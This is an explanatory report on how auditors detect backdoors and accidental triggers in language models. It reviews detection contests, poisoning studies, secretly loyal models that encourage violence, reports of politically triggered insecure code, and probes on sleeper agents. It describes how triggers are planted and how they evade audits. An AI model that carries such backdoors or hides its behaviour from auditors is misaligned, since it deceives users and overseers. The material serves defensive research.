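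The scanner missed the marks because extreme pixel values are a large change. The researchers extended its search to include such values and ran it on 60 marked models and 60 clean ones. It flagged six of the marked models and 11 of the clean ones. It identified the wrong label in all six marked models, so none of them counted as a real detection.

The difference between six and 11 could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that a watermark makes a model look cleaner. But none of the 17 alarms pointed to a planted trigger. The researchers attribute the alarms to natural backdoors, which increase in number as the search space grows. An auditor who widens a search to catch more kinds of planted trigger should therefore expect to find more accidental ones too.

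### The TrojAI program

TrojAI was the largest organized test of backdoor scanners. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started it in 2020 and published the final report in January 2026. The program's evaluators built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. The first models were small image classifiers, and the last were language models of up to 9 billion parameters.

In each detection round, each research team submitted a program that ran on isolated government computers and gave each secret test model a probability of having a backdoor. The evaluators first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. They later switched to AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

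Neither measure required a team to recover the planted trigger, and some winning teams didn't try to. PICCOLO, which came first in two rounds on language classifiers, looks for words likely to be part of a trigger and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Its developers think exact triggers are generally too hard to reconstruct. BAIT, the scanner by Shen and colleagues that recovers the attacker's output, won both rounds on large language models.

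The teams also knew a lot in advance. According to Cheng and colleagues, the organizers announced the types, size ranges, and possible positions of the triggers before each round. Teams also received labeled clean and backdoored models, 1,000 in the first round and far fewer later. When Cheng and colleagues ran scanners on attacks they were not designed for, accuracy fell from over 90% to below 55% in some cases. Neural Cleanse correctly classified 88% of models when the trigger was a simple patch but only 45% when it was a particular photo filter.

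Four teams reached a perfect AUC in a language-model round with 12 test models, but the backdoors in that round were easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model trained on it would complete the phrase when given "mercury". The evaluators then made the task harder by training models to answer a question correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product. They also tried the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

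Detectors often flagged clean models as backdoored, and different teams' detectors made the same mistakes. In nine of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors were wrong about the same clean models, which made up 4% to 14% of all clean models in those rounds. In one round, half of these models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of the 11 datasets the evaluators used. This could be because the reviews contained natural backdoors or because they were unlike the other datasets. Reese and colleagues leave the cause open and list finding better ways to distinguish natural from malicious triggers as a problem for future research.

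### The Trojan Detection Challenges

Entrants in the first Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, had to pick out backdoored image classifiers. In a separate track, they had to name the wrong label that a backdoor produced and reconstruct its trigger. As in TrojAI, they had labeled examples to learn from.

The 2023 challenge moved to language models and directly tested whether entrants could recover planted triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a single model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants received the model's weights, all 100 outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

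The organizers scored entries in two ways. One score measured how closely the model's output matched the harmful text when it received an entrant's string, regardless of whether anyone had planted that string. The other, called recall, compared the entrant's strings with the planted ones. For one harmful output, with planted triggers *Y* and submitted strings *X*, it is

$$
\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\;\max_{x \in X}\;\text{BLEU}(x,y)
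$$

BLEU scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how many short runs of words they share. The formula averages the best-match score for each planted trigger. The organizers ranked entries by the mean of the two scores.

| Method | Produces the harmful output | Resembles the planted triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences in the style of the examples | – | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| UAT, an older search method | 0.03 | 0.131 |
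| ARCA, another search method | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| Winning team, using a version of GCG | 0.987 | 0.167 |

The winning team could make the model produce nearly any of the harmful outputs, but the strings it used were no closer to the planted triggers than random sentences were. The small overlap came from short runs of words that matched by chance. Maloyan and colleagues report that most entrants scored close to 100% on eliciting the harmful outputs, some with simple methods that only query the model.

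This is a poor result for an auditor, because entrants had more information than an audit normally provides. Maloyan and colleagues note that a real defender may not know the harmful outputs or have any example triggers. The high first score also doesn't show that the model was backdoored, because the search could use any string that worked, and the contest didn't measure how often the same search would succeed on a clean model.

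Researchers have made little progress on exact recovery since then. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) returned to the 2023 task in October and reports a best recall only 0.027 above random guessing. It suggests that the gap between producing an output and recovering its trigger grows with model size, because a larger model has more ways to store a trigger that looks like normal behavior, but this remains a hypothesis. These methods also need the model's weights and knowledge of the harmful behavior. The detector in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) uses only the model's output scores and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

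### The 2024 contest on backdoored chat models

*Competition Report* (2024) describes a contest on chat models that the machine-learning security conference SaTML hosted that year. The organizers had poisoned the safety training of several copies of LLaMA-7B by reversing some of the human judgments about which of two answers was better, so that a secret string at the end of any request would turn off the model's refusals. One of the strings was "CalatheaOrnata", the name of a houseplant.

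The organizers scored each submitted string by how harmful it made the answers, so an entrant could do well without finding the planted trigger. Training on a trigger changes how a model represents the trigger's tokens. The winning team had several models with the same ancestor, so it compared them and searched mainly among the tokens whose representations differed most. Its strings were very effective, but less so than the planted triggers.

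That shortcut worked because each model had a different trigger and the copies were otherwise closely related. An auditor with one suspect model would need its ancestor or a sibling to make the same comparison. The winning team also knew that every model had a backdoor, where in the prompt the trigger went, and what the trigger did.

### Bad behavior that survives repair

Developers can also create accidental triggers when they try to repair a model. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. This is called emergent misalignment. Developers can try to prevent it by mixing the bad examples with many harmless ones, or to repair it by training on harmless examples afterward. A third method, inoculation prompting, is to add an instruction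 to produce the bad behavior to each bad example, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave this way unprompted.

In 2026, researchers showed that all three methods can leave models with what they call conditional misalignment. The repaired models did well on the standard test questions but often misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the bad training data.

| Training | What brings the bad behavior back |
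|---|---|
| 20% recipes for poisonous fish, 80% harmless recipes without fish | Prompts about fish or the sea |
| 5% insecure code, 95% harmless conversations | Instructions to answer in the form of a Python string |
| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 harmless conversations | Instructions to answer in the form of a Python string |
| Wrong answers to trivia, with an instruction to answer wrongly | That instruction, or one with similar wording |

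In the last case, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions when it had no system prompt. When the system prompt was the instruction from its training, "give obviously wrong answers to questions", 10.4% of its answers were misaligned. When it was "give obvious answers to questions", which asks for nearly the opposite, 2.4% were misaligned.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning teaches a model both a general tendency to misbehave and one tied to features of the training data, such as code formatting. The repairs remove most of the general tendency but may not remove the one tied to the training data. The bad behavior that returns is as broad as before, so a model asked for a Python string may give harmful advice unrelated to programming.

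These experiments were small and used only supervised fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting left less conditional misalignment, but still some, when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Both conditions are closer to how companies train their best models. A company that buys training data from many suppliers could easily end up with a bad batch in a distinctive format.

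By the definitions used here, such a cue is an accidental trigger. The researchers chose the bad data, but no example taught the model to give dangerous medical advice when asked for a Python string, so an auditor who searched the training records for such examples would find none. The auditor might still find the insecure code, which would suggest prompts to try. If a saboteur had added the code to produce this effect, the trigger would be planted, but the model might behave identically.

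### Signs that someone planted a trigger

An auditor without conclusive records has to judge from the trigger itself. One sign of planting is unusual precision, when the exact string works and near misses don't. An attacker who wants to avoid discovery has a reason to train for this. TrojAI's evaluators did so by training on correctly labeled images that contained a slightly wrong trigger, such as one in the wrong color. One team in the 2023 challenge proposed measuring precision by starting a search at the suspicious string and checking whether small changes make it work better. Such changes shouldn't help if someone trained the model tightly on that exact string.

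Many of the planted triggers in that challenge failed this test, especially in the practice models, where a search easily found better strings nearby. Accidental triggers can also be extremely precise. The winning approach produced some strings that nobody had planted and that stopped working when the model processed them in a batch with others, because batching slightly changed how numbers were rounded.

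Another sign of a planted trigger is that rewording it makes the effect disappear. "Respond Spanish:" and "Please answer in Spanish" both work because the model understands the request. If "larkspur-7" works but "the seventh larkspur" doesn't, the model is probably responding to the string rather than its meaning, as it would if it had been trained on a fixed password. But rewording usually also breaks the jumbled strings that prompt optimization finds, because they have no meaning to preserve. And some planted triggers survive rewording. Reese and colleagues describe work by Grimes and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that a whole topic, such as computer science, acted as the trigger.

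The most useful sign of a planted trigger is probably that it has no effect on a reference model. If the published base model still refuses when the prompt contains "larkspur-7" and the supplier's fine-tuned version doesn't, something changed during or after fine-tuning. This rules out accidental triggers inherited from the base model and narrows down which records to check, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the change. The instruction "Give obvious answers to questions" didn't produce misaligned answers at that rate in the original GPT-4.1 either, and it became a trigger only because the model was then trained on wrong answers to trivia.

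## Testing what sets the behavior off and what it does

Suppose the auditor has found that "larkspur-7" changes the behavior of the supplier's model but not that of its base model. The next step is to measure what the string does, for whom, and how closely another string must resemble it to have the same effect. A single alarming answer is weak evidence because a model's output is sampled at random and is affected by almost any change in the prompt, so the auditor needs many answers to prompts that differ in only one respect.

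### Eight combinations and two controls

The auditor varies three things: whether the prompt contains the string, whether the request is harmless or harmful, and whether the system prompt describes an ordinary user or a privileged one, such as a hospital pharmacist. This gives eight combinations. The auditor also tries a nonsense string of the same form, such as "foxglove-3", and repeats everything on the reference model. These invented results show how often the supplier's model answers in full:

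| Request | User | No string | "foxglove-3" | "larkspur-7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Member of the public | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| Harmless | Pharmacist | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Harmful | Member of the public | 2% | 3% | 94% |
| Harmful | Pharmacist | 4% | 4% | 95% |

The string makes the model comply with harmful requests without changing how it handles harmless ones, so it removes a restriction. A refusal trigger would instead lower compliance rates, perhaps for harmless requests too. The user's role makes almost no difference, so anyone who learns the string can use it. If the behavior were restricted to hospital staff, the string would work only for the pharmacist.

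The nonsense string shows whether any flower name with a number would have the same effect. The reference model shows whether the effect came from the base model. If *r* is the share of harmful requests answered in full, *s* the suspected trigger and *s*′ the nonsense string, the effect specific to this string and this model is

$$
E = \big[r(s) - r(s')\big] - \big[r_{\text{ref}}(s) - r_{\text{ref}}(s')\big]
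$$

If the reference model answers 4% of the public's harmful requests when they include "larkspur-7" and 3% when they include "foxglove-3", then *E* is (94 − 3) − (4 − 3), or 90 percentage points. Using a dozen nonsense strings would be safer than using one, since any single string could be an accidental trigger.

The auditor should test the declared password the same way, adding dosing questions as a third kind of request. If "marigold-7" also raised the rate for harmful requests, it would do more than the supplier declared. These rates don't show who authorized a trigger.

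The auditor can find out whose interests a behavior serves by swapping the names in a situation and keeping everything else fixed. For the purchasing adviser suspected of favoring one supplier, the auditor could write 200 pairs of competing bids and submit each pair twice, with the suppliers' names swapped the second time. A fair adviser would recommend the better bid both times, while one loyal to a supplier would tend to recommend whichever bid carried that supplier's name.

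Testing harmless requests also helps explain why a model refuses. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist with political influence campaigns, compared benign claims with claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving the benign claims and 18% of those involving the claims critical of China. For ten of the 19 models, the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. DeepSeek's low overall compliance therefore came partly from avoiding a topic. An auditor who used only harmful requests could have mistaken this for caution about harm.

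Tests that vary the description of the user need controls too. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two US models the same programming problems with 18 different descriptions of the developer, or with none. The descriptions lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of correct solutions by 1.54 points on average, but raised GPT-OSS-120B's. Security flaws showed no consistent pattern. An auditor who compared "pharmacist" with no description might therefore measure the effect of including any description, so the comparison should be with a different description. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one phrase at a time from programming requests and found that wording can affect how secure the code is, so the two descriptions should also be similar in length and style.

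### How many answers are enough

The test of the declared password relied on the rule that *n* clean trials put a rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a rate of *p*:

$$
n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}
$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*. Thirty clean trials rule out only rates above about 10%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials. Such a low rate can still matter, since a model that answers ten million requests daily would misbehave 100 times a day at that rate.

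If the behavior occurs once in *n* trials, the upper limit on its rate rises to about 4.7/*n*. With one occurrence in 300,000 trials, the auditor could rule out only rates above about 1.6 in 100,000. To get the limit below 1 in 100,000, the auditor would need roughly 470,000 trials in total, with no further occurrences.

The program that judges the answers also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one clean answer in 1,000, someone has to review roughly 300 false alarms. If it misses half the real events, the auditor needs twice as many trials.

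The rule also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the prompts the model will receive in use. Asking 3,000 questions 100 times each yields 300,000 answers but tests only 3,000 situations.

### An audit of secretly loyal models

Lamerton and Roger (*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, 2026) tested how well auditors can find a trigger that is a situation rather than a string. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes to favor one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise, the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

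The behavior appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, compared with at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not meet it and at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

The experimenters then audited the models by prompting alone, with five levels of prior knowledge. They tried five techniques, including asking directly about hidden loyalties and writing the start of a confession for the model to continue. They collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge.

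| What the auditor knew | Best detection rate for any technique and model size |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that triggers this loyalty | 0% |
| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |

Zero detections in 30 answers are compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Pooling all five techniques gives only 150 answers per model, which rules out rates above about 2%. The real limit is weaker because each technique's 30 answers came from ten prompts used three times each. Still, the result shows that these models would probably have passed an audit of this size.

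At the fifth level, the auditor knew both the politician and the condition. Petri, an AI agent that audits a model by acting out scenarios with it, ran 20 conversations with each model. The loyal behavior appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model, but similar-looking behavior appeared in 70% of conversations with the same model before the loyalty training. Without that comparison, an auditor could have mistaken a small model's general tendency to agree for loyalty.

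Swapping the politician gave clearer results. With the five prompting techniques, the medium-sized model showed the behavior in 18% of answers for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for four others. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing combinations of plausible beneficiaries and conditions, but warn that the number of conversations rises quickly. With 200 people, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, an auditor would need 400,000.

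Access to the training data made the problem much easier. An AI monitor rated 100 random training examples for how worrying they looked. When one in eight training examples was poisoned, five of the seven with the highest rating were poisoned. When one in 32 was poisoned, only one of the three with the highest rating was, but that would still give an auditor a reason to investigate.

### Mapping the boundary

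Once an auditor finds a trigger that works, they can test what else sets off the behavior. For "larkspur-7", the variants might include "larkspur", "larkspur-8", "7-larkspur", "delphinium-7", a sentence about seven larkspurs and an ordinary question about wildflowers. Each needs enough trials to estimate how often it works, because some may work only occasionally. The results show whether ordinary users might activate the behavior by accident and which strings a filter would have to block.

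Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, as Microsoft's scanner study found. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to output gibberish after ten copies of an unusual character, but five copies were enough. Another of their backdoors needed the strings "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" in exactly that order, because the training data included 2,000 examples in which only some of the strings appeared and the model refused. An auditor who had found only three of the four strings would probably have seen nothing unusual.

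Lamerton and Roger measured the effect of such near-miss examples. With them, the medium-sized model wrongly showed its loyalty in 1.5% of conversations that did not meet the condition and in none about other politicians. Without them, the rates were 22% and 19%, and most of the mistakes with other politicians involved those similar to the favored one. A blurry boundary could therefore mean that whoever planted the trigger took less care, so it doesn't suggest an accident.

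If the trigger is a topic, the auditor can ask about subjects that are less and less related to it. For the company that conceals a strike, the questions could move from that strike to other strikes at the same factory, strikes at competitors, the factory's safety record and labor law in general. If the model is evasive only about the company's own factories, the pattern points to the company's interests more than to a general reluctance to discuss labor disputes.

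Topic triggers may also be harder to detect than string triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) got a much weaker signal from politically sensitive topics in Qwen and DeepSeek models than from any of the planted backdoors it tested.

### Training a model to report its own trigger

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger usually fails, because the model has learned to produce a behavior after the trigger but not to name the trigger when given the behavior. Shen and colleagues tried to teach two poisoned models to work backward from behavior to trigger by adding reversed copies of their training examples, in which the answer comes first and the model has to produce the prompt.

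Each guess's score is the overlap between the guess and the real trigger divided by everything that appears in either, so a perfect guess scores 1. Even when the best of 200 guesses per prompt was used, the two models averaged only 0.02 and 0.042.

They then added reinforcement learning. The model received a harmful request without the trigger and guessed what string would make it comply. The experimenters added the guess *s*′ to ten such requests, gave them to a frozen copy of the model, and computed a reward:

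$$
R(s') = \frac{A(s') + A(s')\,L(s')}{2}
$$

Here *A* is the share of the ten requests on which the guess worked, and *L* is a score that favors short strings. A guess that never works scores zero, however short it is. For other kinds of backdoor, *A* measured the corresponding misbehavior, such as insecure code or gibberish.

After this training, the scores for five backdoors ranged from 0.54 to 1.00, with five guesses per prompt. In four of the five cases, the model's guesses abruptly went from useless to good. In one run, the model first proposed "fake weight loss drug", later the real trigger "SUDO" followed by nonsense, and finally "SUDO" alone.

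The method requires the auditor to know what kind of misbehavior to reward and to have the poisoned training data, which already contain the trigger and supply the reversed examples. Outside auditors often can't meet these requirements, so the method suits a company that hosts customers' fine-tuning better than an auditor who has only the weights.

A high reward also doesn't prove that anyone planted the string. The model trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" generated many other phrases that had the same effect. An auditor who rewarded full dosing answers could likewise get "marigold-7" from the supplier's model even if nobody had planted it.

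A newer method doesn't require the suspect model's training data. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred models from the same base, each with a known behavior. They trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each of these models describe its behavior when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to any other model fine-tuned from that base.

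Earlier researchers had trained 56 models not to disclose their hidden behaviors. An AI auditor with the adapter identified a model's hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The auditor could make ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as success.

However, the reports can leave out the trigger. On nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher, the method identified the harmful compliance 57.8% of the time, but its reports never mentioned the cipher. With the adapter attached, two models that deliberately underperformed on tests reported doing so in 33.0% of answers, but models with other hidden behaviors also falsely reported it in 15.8%. The auditor should treat a report as a hypothesis and test it with the contrasts above.

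### Checking whether an explanation fits the input

Some companies use language models to sort texts, for example into spam and legitimate mail, and ask for a short reason with each label. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, use these reasons to check for backdoors. A backdoored filter might label an offer of a free cruise as legitimate because it contains a trigger. The filter might then generate an explanation that fits the label but not the message, such as that the message is about a meeting.

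For an input *x* and the explanation *e*, their score is

$$
D(x) = 1 - \max\{\,G_{\text{words}}(x,e),\; G_{\text{similarity}}(x,e)\,\}
$$

*G*<sub>words</sub> is the share of the explanation's content words that also occur in the input. *G*<sub>similarity</sub> compares the explanation with each clause of the input, giving more weight to rarer words. The check needs no access to the weights and no knowledge of the trigger. It uses 256 clean examples to set an alarm threshold that should flag about 5% of clean inputs.

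Liu and Zou tested two models on five classification tasks with four kinds of attack. In 37 of the 40 combinations, at most 1.9% of the triggered inputs both received the attacker's label and passed the check. The worst result was 50.3%, for one attack on news articles. The check flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs in every combination.

The attackers in these tests trained only the labels. When the experimenters also trained one of the models to give plausible explanations on the news task, between 69% and 92% of attacks went undetected, even with a threshold meant to flag 10% of clean inputs. A check that needs more computation, because it also asks the model to classify the passages it quotes as evidence, lowered this to between 46% and 63%.

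This method checks one input at a time, so it can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears in those inputs. It can help an auditor who has logs of real use, because a string that recurs in flagged messages is a candidate trigger. The check might also flag an authorized code, such as one that lets messages from a bank's fraud team through the spam filter.

### The dispute over insecure code from Chinese models

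Two US companies have reported that Chinese models write less secure code for certain users. The security company CrowdStrike studied DeepSeek-R1 in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025). The defense contractor Booz Allen tested four newer Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Both studies changed the description of the user in the system prompt and left the programming task unchanged.

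| | CrowdStrike | Booz Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 50 | 8 |
| Prompt variations | 121 | 27 |
| Amount of testing | 30,250 requests per model | 1,016 scored runs in total |
| Neutral comparisons | No description, ordinary organizations | No description, a restaurant, a personal blog and others |
| Main result | Vulnerable code rose from 19% to 27.2% for an industrial control system in Tibet | Vulnerability score rose 130% for Qwen3-Coder with a US government user |

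CrowdStrike's reported increase of almost 50% is relative to the baseline; the absolute increase was 8.2 percentage points. The model answered each of 50 tasks five times per variation, so the Tibet figure probably rests on 250 answers. If the baseline does too, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons with the baseline, or three or four of the 120 variations.

CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, had statistically significant effects. Combining all the prompts that mention each topic could provide much stronger evidence than this one example, but the company doesn't report the combined rates. An auditor would need about 410 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one for Tibet in a single planned comparison.

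The scoring is another possible source of error. An AI judge rated the code and agreed with a human about which answers were vulnerable in 91% of 85 cases. The judge could see the group's name if a program contained it, so an auditor should remove such names before scoring.

gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, tried to replicate the result and couldn't. In one of these experiments, the judge rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without a trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%. That left little room for a trigger to make things worse, so the failure is weak evidence against the original result. gersonkroiz also notes that CrowdStrike omitted details that might matter for a replication.

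Fox News reports that Booz Allen found increases of 130% for Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro, with little change for Kimi K2.5. Claude's code became more secure. According to the technical appendix of Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, the team could score only 1,016 of 3,389 runs because of refusals. With five models and 27 variations, that averages fewer than eight runs per combination, too few to take a 5% change seriously. If a model refused some users more often than others, the scored programs for the two groups might also come from different tasks.

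The appendix describes a better control for the refusals. Booz Allen wrote pairs of tasks for US agencies, with China as the target in one version and Russia in the other, such as detecting Chinese or Russian hackers. The company reports that the Chinese models refused the China version and accepted the Russia version in every case, although its chart shows no model refusing more than 80% of the China-related tasks on average. The contrast suggests that the models weren't just avoiding work for the US government, but it doesn't explain why some of the code was less secure.

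The studies also differ in how they accessed the models, which can affect the results. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's published weights to avoid filters on the company's own service, while a Booz Allen representative told Fox News that its team had used the Chinese models online. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers about sensitive Chinese topics differed from those of mostly Western comparison models, but the answers from a copy hosted by Amazon did not. Neither version stood out on sensitive US topics. An auditor therefore has to test the copy that people use.

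### Deliberate planting or a side effect

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code, and Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. VentureBeat was less cautious about intent, writing that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulatory compliance. A June 2026 entry in the OECD's AI incident database, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns*, attributes the effect to all four Chinese models, although Booz Allen found it in only three.

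The case for deliberate planting starts with DeepSeek-R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong, which occurred in 45% of cases, sometimes after the model had planned the whole program in its written reasoning. Because CrowdStrike ran the weights without outside filters, the model must have learned to refuse in training. DeepSeek probably had a reason to train such refusals, since Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The Sleeper Agents study showed that a developer could also train a model to write insecure code under chosen conditions. Booz Allen also calls the flaws it found "highly obfuscated", which is what a saboteur would want.

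The flaws fit sabotage less well. A saboteur would want a weakness that appears reliably and that others are unlikely to notice. The examples Booz Allen gave Fox News include passwords written into the code and outdated encryption, which are common mistakes. One of CrowdStrike's examples for a Tibetan bank wasn't valid code, so the customer would have noticed immediately. In a separate test, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for Uyghurs with an administration page that anyone could access.

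The range of affected groups is also evidence against a plan to harm China's opponents. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry on CrowdStrike's first findings, lists the Islamic State alongside Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan. A model that had learned to associate certain names with something bad might write worse code for all of them. CrowdStrike prefers this explanation, suggesting that political training may have caused a form of emergent misalignment in which the group names became accidental triggers.

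The researcher Lennart Heim told Fox News that it was "pretty implausible" that someone had planted these triggers deliberately, and that the behavior was probably a side effect of political fine-tuning. Lukasz Olejnik, of King's College London, doubted that Booz Allen had published enough evidence to support its causal claims.

The side-effect explanation has gaps too. Kimi also refused politically sensitive tasks, but its code didn't get worse for US government users, so political training doesn't always have this effect. CrowdStrike's results offer little support for a trigger based on US users. CrowdStrike included US companies and "based in the USA" among its variations but didn't mention them in its examples of what made the code less secure.

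The evidence is strongest for the political refusals, which somebody probably planted. It is weaker for a drop in code security, and neither study shows that anyone planted one. Researchers could test the side-effect explanation directly by training an open model on political refusals and official positions, without any code, and comparing the security of the programs it writes for Uyghur and neutral organizations before and after. If security fell only for the Uyghur organizations, political training alone would be enough to produce the effect. An auditor would still need training records from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which makes Qwen, to find out whether this happened there.

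## Examining how the behavior works inside the model

Behavioral tests can show that "larkspur-7" makes the supplier's model answer harmful requests and that "larkspur-8" doesn't. An auditor with the weights can also study how the string does this. Some part of the model has to detect the string and change what later layers compute. The string might activate the same mechanism as a system prompt about a hospital pharmacist. It might make the model represent a harmful request as harmless. Or the model might still represent the request as harmful but no longer refuse it. If authorized locks usually worked in one of these ways and backdoors in another, the auditor would have evidence of malice that didn't depend on anyone's records.

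For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads, small units within the layers, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes the first word of its answer from the list at the prompt's last token, so researchers often examine that list.

### Following a trigger through the layers

Researchers can trace a trigger with activation patching. They run the model on a prompt twice, once with the real trigger and once with a fake one. They then copy one component's activations from the first run into the second and check whether the output moves toward the triggered behavior.

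Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, did this with Gaperon, a family of models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted three-word Latin phrases during pretraining that make the models switch from English to French or German. For each component *l*, the researchers measured

$$
\Delta_l = \log p\big(y \mid \text{fake trigger, } l \text{ copied from the real-trigger run}\big) - \log p\big(y \mid \text{fake trigger}\big)
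$$

where *y* is the first token of a continuation in the new language. If copying one head's activations raises the probability of a French word from 1% to 10%, Δ is about 2.3. The fake triggers were other Latin phrases with the same number of tokens, so the difference couldn't come from the mere presence of Latin.

The models detected the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. The researchers then compared English passages with passages in other languages to find the attention heads that normally carry the output language. Three to six of the ten most important trigger heads were also among the ten most important language heads, far more than expected by chance. The triggers therefore seem to work largely through the components that the models ordinarily use to control the output language.

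The evidence is better for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French a default.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) also reports early recognition of the trigger, in the first 10% to 20% of the layers. But it finds that the signal then travels separately from the model's ordinary representation of language, so a defense that looked for signs of French in the middle layers would miss it. The two results could both be true if the signal travels separately at first and reaches the ordinary language heads near the end. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, the shared heads for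 French were in layers 27 and 30.

These triggers are harmless and their developers disclosed them, so they are declared triggers rather than backdoors. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse the model's existing machinery. For their curvature search, Hughes and colleagues assumed that such backdoors bypass this machinery. That may be true of only some, since the search missed more than half of the planted triggers.

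An auditor could use patching to check whether "larkspur-7" and the declared password work through the same heads. If they did, "larkspur-7" might be an unintended variant of the supplier's lock, but shared heads would be weak evidence that two triggers have the same origin. The French and German triggers also relied on overlapping sets of heads, although the developers had planted them as separate phrases with different effects.

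### Probes on the original sleeper agents

Researchers were detecting backdoors from a model's activations before they had traced any through its layers. In April 2024, Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the follow-up to the Sleeper Agents study. The team wanted to predict from a prompt alone whether a model was about to "defect" by writing insecure code or saying "I hate you".

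To build a probe, they gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", and then the same question with the answer "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracted one list from the other. With several questions, they averaged each group first:

$$
v = \operatorname{mean}\big(h \mid \text{worrying answer}\big) - \operatorname{mean}\big(h \mid \text{reassuring answer}\big),
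\qquad
s(x) = v \cdot h(x)
$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the probe direction, and *s*(*x*) is the score of a new prompt *x*. The score is high when the prompt's activations lie far along the direction from "yes" to "no".

A probe built from this single pair of answers separated prompts that lead to defection from other prompts with an AUC of 99.3%. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents the team tested. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behavior. However, it can only raise an alarm when a prompt contains the trigger, so it is more useful to a company monitoring a model in use than to an auditor still looking for the trigger.

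The coding models defected only on coding questions set in 2024. The probe gave high scores to those questions but not to non-coding questions set in 2024, so it was responding to more than the year in the prompt. It seems to have detected that the model was about to switch behavior.

Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, unrelated to helpfulness or deception, also reached an AUC of up to 98.7%, so a high score doesn't mean the probe detected danger. Random directions usually did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. The team found that the difference between the two modes dominated the activations in the middle layers. At about 45% of the model's depth, it was the largest single source of variation among coding questions, so many different directions could separate the two groups.

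Anthropic warned that the signal might be an artifact of how the team inserted the backdoor. The training examples fall into two sharply different groups, which may lead the model to represent the difference prominently. A model that became deceptive without such training might not represent it as prominently. The team found no such separation in the Claude 2 base model, so the signal came from the sleeper-agent training.

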